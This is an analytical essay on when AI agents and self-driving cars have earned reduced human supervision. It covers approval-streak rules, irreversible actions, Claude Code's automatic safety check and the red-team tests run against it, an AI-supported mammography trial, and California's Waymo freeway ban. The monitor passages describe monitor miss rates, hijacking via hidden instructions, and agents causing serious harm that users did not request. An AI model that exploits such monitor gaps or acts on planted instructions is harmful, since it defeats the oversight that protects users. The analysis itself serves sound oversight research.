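Taneja and Weber propose a rule for how many approvals in a row an AI agent needs before their software stops requiring approval for a type of action. The user sets a tolerable failure rate for each type, and the zero-failure bound gives the number of approvals. They suggest tolerating 5 percent for ordinary shell commands, which takes 59 approvals; 10 percent for documentation edits, which takes 29; and 2 percent for changes to a program's main business logic, which takes 149. One rejection resets the count to zero.

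With these resets, an agent that fails 5 percent of the time needs about 392 reviews, on average, to reach 59 approvals in a row. Taneja and Weber present this as the real burden of the rule, which they consider reasonable only for frequent actions that can do little harm. The resets also weaken the test, because an agent with exactly the failure rate it is supposed to rule out can start again after every rejection and will eventually pass. The 95 percent confidence applies only to a single attempt. The table shows how long different agents take to pass, assuming the reviewer catches every failure.

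| True failure rate | Average reviews before 59 approvals in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69 |
| 1% | 81 |
| 5% | 392 |
| 10% | about 5,000 |

The rule delays bad agents, but they still pass eventually. Under Belyaev's rule, if each rejection added 59 to the approvals still needed, an agent that fails 5 percent of the time would have only about a 6 percent chance of ever passing. An agent that fails once in 200 actions would still pass, after an average of about 84 reviews instead of 69.

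Taneja and Weber's rule also ends review of that type of action once the agent qualifies. If the user still reviewed a random one in ten of those actions, they could discover that ending full review was a mistake. If the agent's true failure rate were 5 percent, the user would see a failure after about 200 further actions, and would have missed about nine others by then.

Users who apply the rule to many types of action can expect to promote some agents wrongly. If an agent fails at exactly the tolerated rate on each of 100 types, it will qualify for about five of them on the first attempt alone. Also, because a person approved every action in the record, the count may reflect that person's care as much as the agent's reliability.

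Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes the software, so they have an interest in presenting such permissions as workable. They acknowledge that their product does not yet follow their proposal. For every eligible type of action, it stops asking by default after ten approvals, which they calculate is 3 to 15 times too few.

### Actions that cannot be undone

In Taneja and Weber's scheme, 13 of the 33 types of action never qualify for reduced supervision, no matter how long the agent's clean record is. They include deleting a code repository, reading passwords and releasing software to users. Even if a clean record makes a harmful deletion less likely, the deleted data would be just as hard to recover.

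The break-even formula leads to almost the same policy. Suppose a harmful action would cost $5 million, and a $0.50 check catches 90 percent of such actions. The break-even failure rate is then about 1 in 9 million, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 27 million clean actions, more than any supervisor will see. An irreversible action that does little harm, such as sending a routine message to a colleague, could still qualify for less checking, because the case for permanent checking depends on how large the loss is as well as whether anyone can undo it.

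Dodge's rule is a poor fit for actions that can't be undone, because it limits the average number of failures and accepts that some will get through. Reviewing a sample afterwards can reveal that an agent deleted a database, but it can't restore the data. The supervisor has to check each such action before the agent takes it, or prevent it altogether.

Making the action reversible is often the best step. If a tested backup reduces the cost of a wrong deletion from $5,000 to $50, the break-even failure rate at a 90 percent catch rate rises from 1.1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 100. The number of clean tasks needed for a 95 percent bound falls from about 27,000 to about 270. The backup then needs checking, since the lower figure depends on it working.

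Permanent approval prompts do not help much if people click through them. Anthropic applies a stricter rule to some actions in Claude Code's auto mode, where an automatic check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It designed the check never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is harder to do by reflex than pressing "yes".

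### Testing less supervision directly

All these rules use a record made under close supervision to predict what will happen with less. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by randomly assigning tasks to more or less supervision and comparing the results.

A Swedish trial tested reduced supervision in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each scan. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software estimated the risk in each scan. Most scans went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk went to two. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other, and the AI group had no more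 false alarms than the other. Interim results had shown that the AI-supported method cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to the medical news site ecancer (2026).

The researchers also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. Some of these are new, but others are cancers that the readers missed, which can't be identified from the screening results alone. These cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, but an increase would have suggested that screening was missing more cancers.

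The trial is good evidence for the whole arrangement, but it doesn't show that one radiologist without AI is as good as two, because the researchers added the software and removed a radiologist at the same time. It also doesn't show whether radiologists will check less carefully after years of working with the software.

In the planted-command experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, the testers blocked 13.6 percent of the commands, and an automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, or about 5 percent, so using both would have stopped 89.6 percent, hardly more than the check alone. With the costs assumed earlier, having people this inattentive approve what the check allows would be worthwhile only if more than about 19 in 10,000 of those actions were dangerous.

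This is strong evidence that an automatic check can recognise obvious dangers better than people who click through prompts. It is weaker evidence about real work, where people have more to lose and dangers may be less obvious. The experiment also measured only whether the people and the check stopped dangerous commands, not how often the check blocked harmless ones. At one customer, Gusto, the check blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions. Anthropic cites this as a sign that the check is useful, but some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

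Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode, compared with 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so they may have done different kinds of work in each.

Two outside companies tested the check against deliberate attacks. Anthropic used the results from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to improve the check, after which the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models in auto mode using hidden instructions, and none succeeded. That result is weak evidence about the check itself, because only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded even when Anthropic's latest models ran without it. The 720 attempts also repeated 72 scenarios ten times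 each. If every repetition of a scenario had the same outcome, the test would rule out only success rates above about 4 percent, whereas 720 independent attempts would rule out rates above about 0.4 percent.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, but it still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers use). A more convincing test would randomly assign willing users to manual or automatic approval in their ordinary work, then have independent reviewers look for harm in both groups.

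Auto mode also has a rule for restoring supervision. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. This resembles Dodge's return to full inspection, but only blocked actions count, so a dangerous action that the check misses doesn't trigger a return to manual approval.

### Removing the safety driver in California

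California lets companies withdraw human supervision from self-driving cars only in stages. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a full service. Under rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026, the company must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), no other state requires a specific number of test miles.

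Driving 50,000 miles is not enough to establish that a car is safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 crashes with an injury per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car with five times that crash rate would still have about a 39 percent chance of completing a 50,000-mile stage without such a crash. The mileage can expose frequent problems, but most of the evidence about rare ones has to come from elsewhere. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

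The rules also limit how far a company can rely on an old record. A company needs a modified permit if it makes any of seven specified changes, such as altering the level of automation or the days the cars operate. Inside Global Tech reports that the company must then complete additional miles and provide a further safety case.

The DMV can also take back part of a permission by limiting the number of cars, their speed, or where and in what weather they drive. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo from California's freeways. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), three of the company's cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and in another incident a Waymo had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction area and there was no collision. The DMV acted because the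 cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, even after earlier corrections and restrictions.

The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). It applies only to freeways, so Waymo can keep operating on other roads, where its record is strong. That record was little help in judging the risk on Highway 101 because Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.
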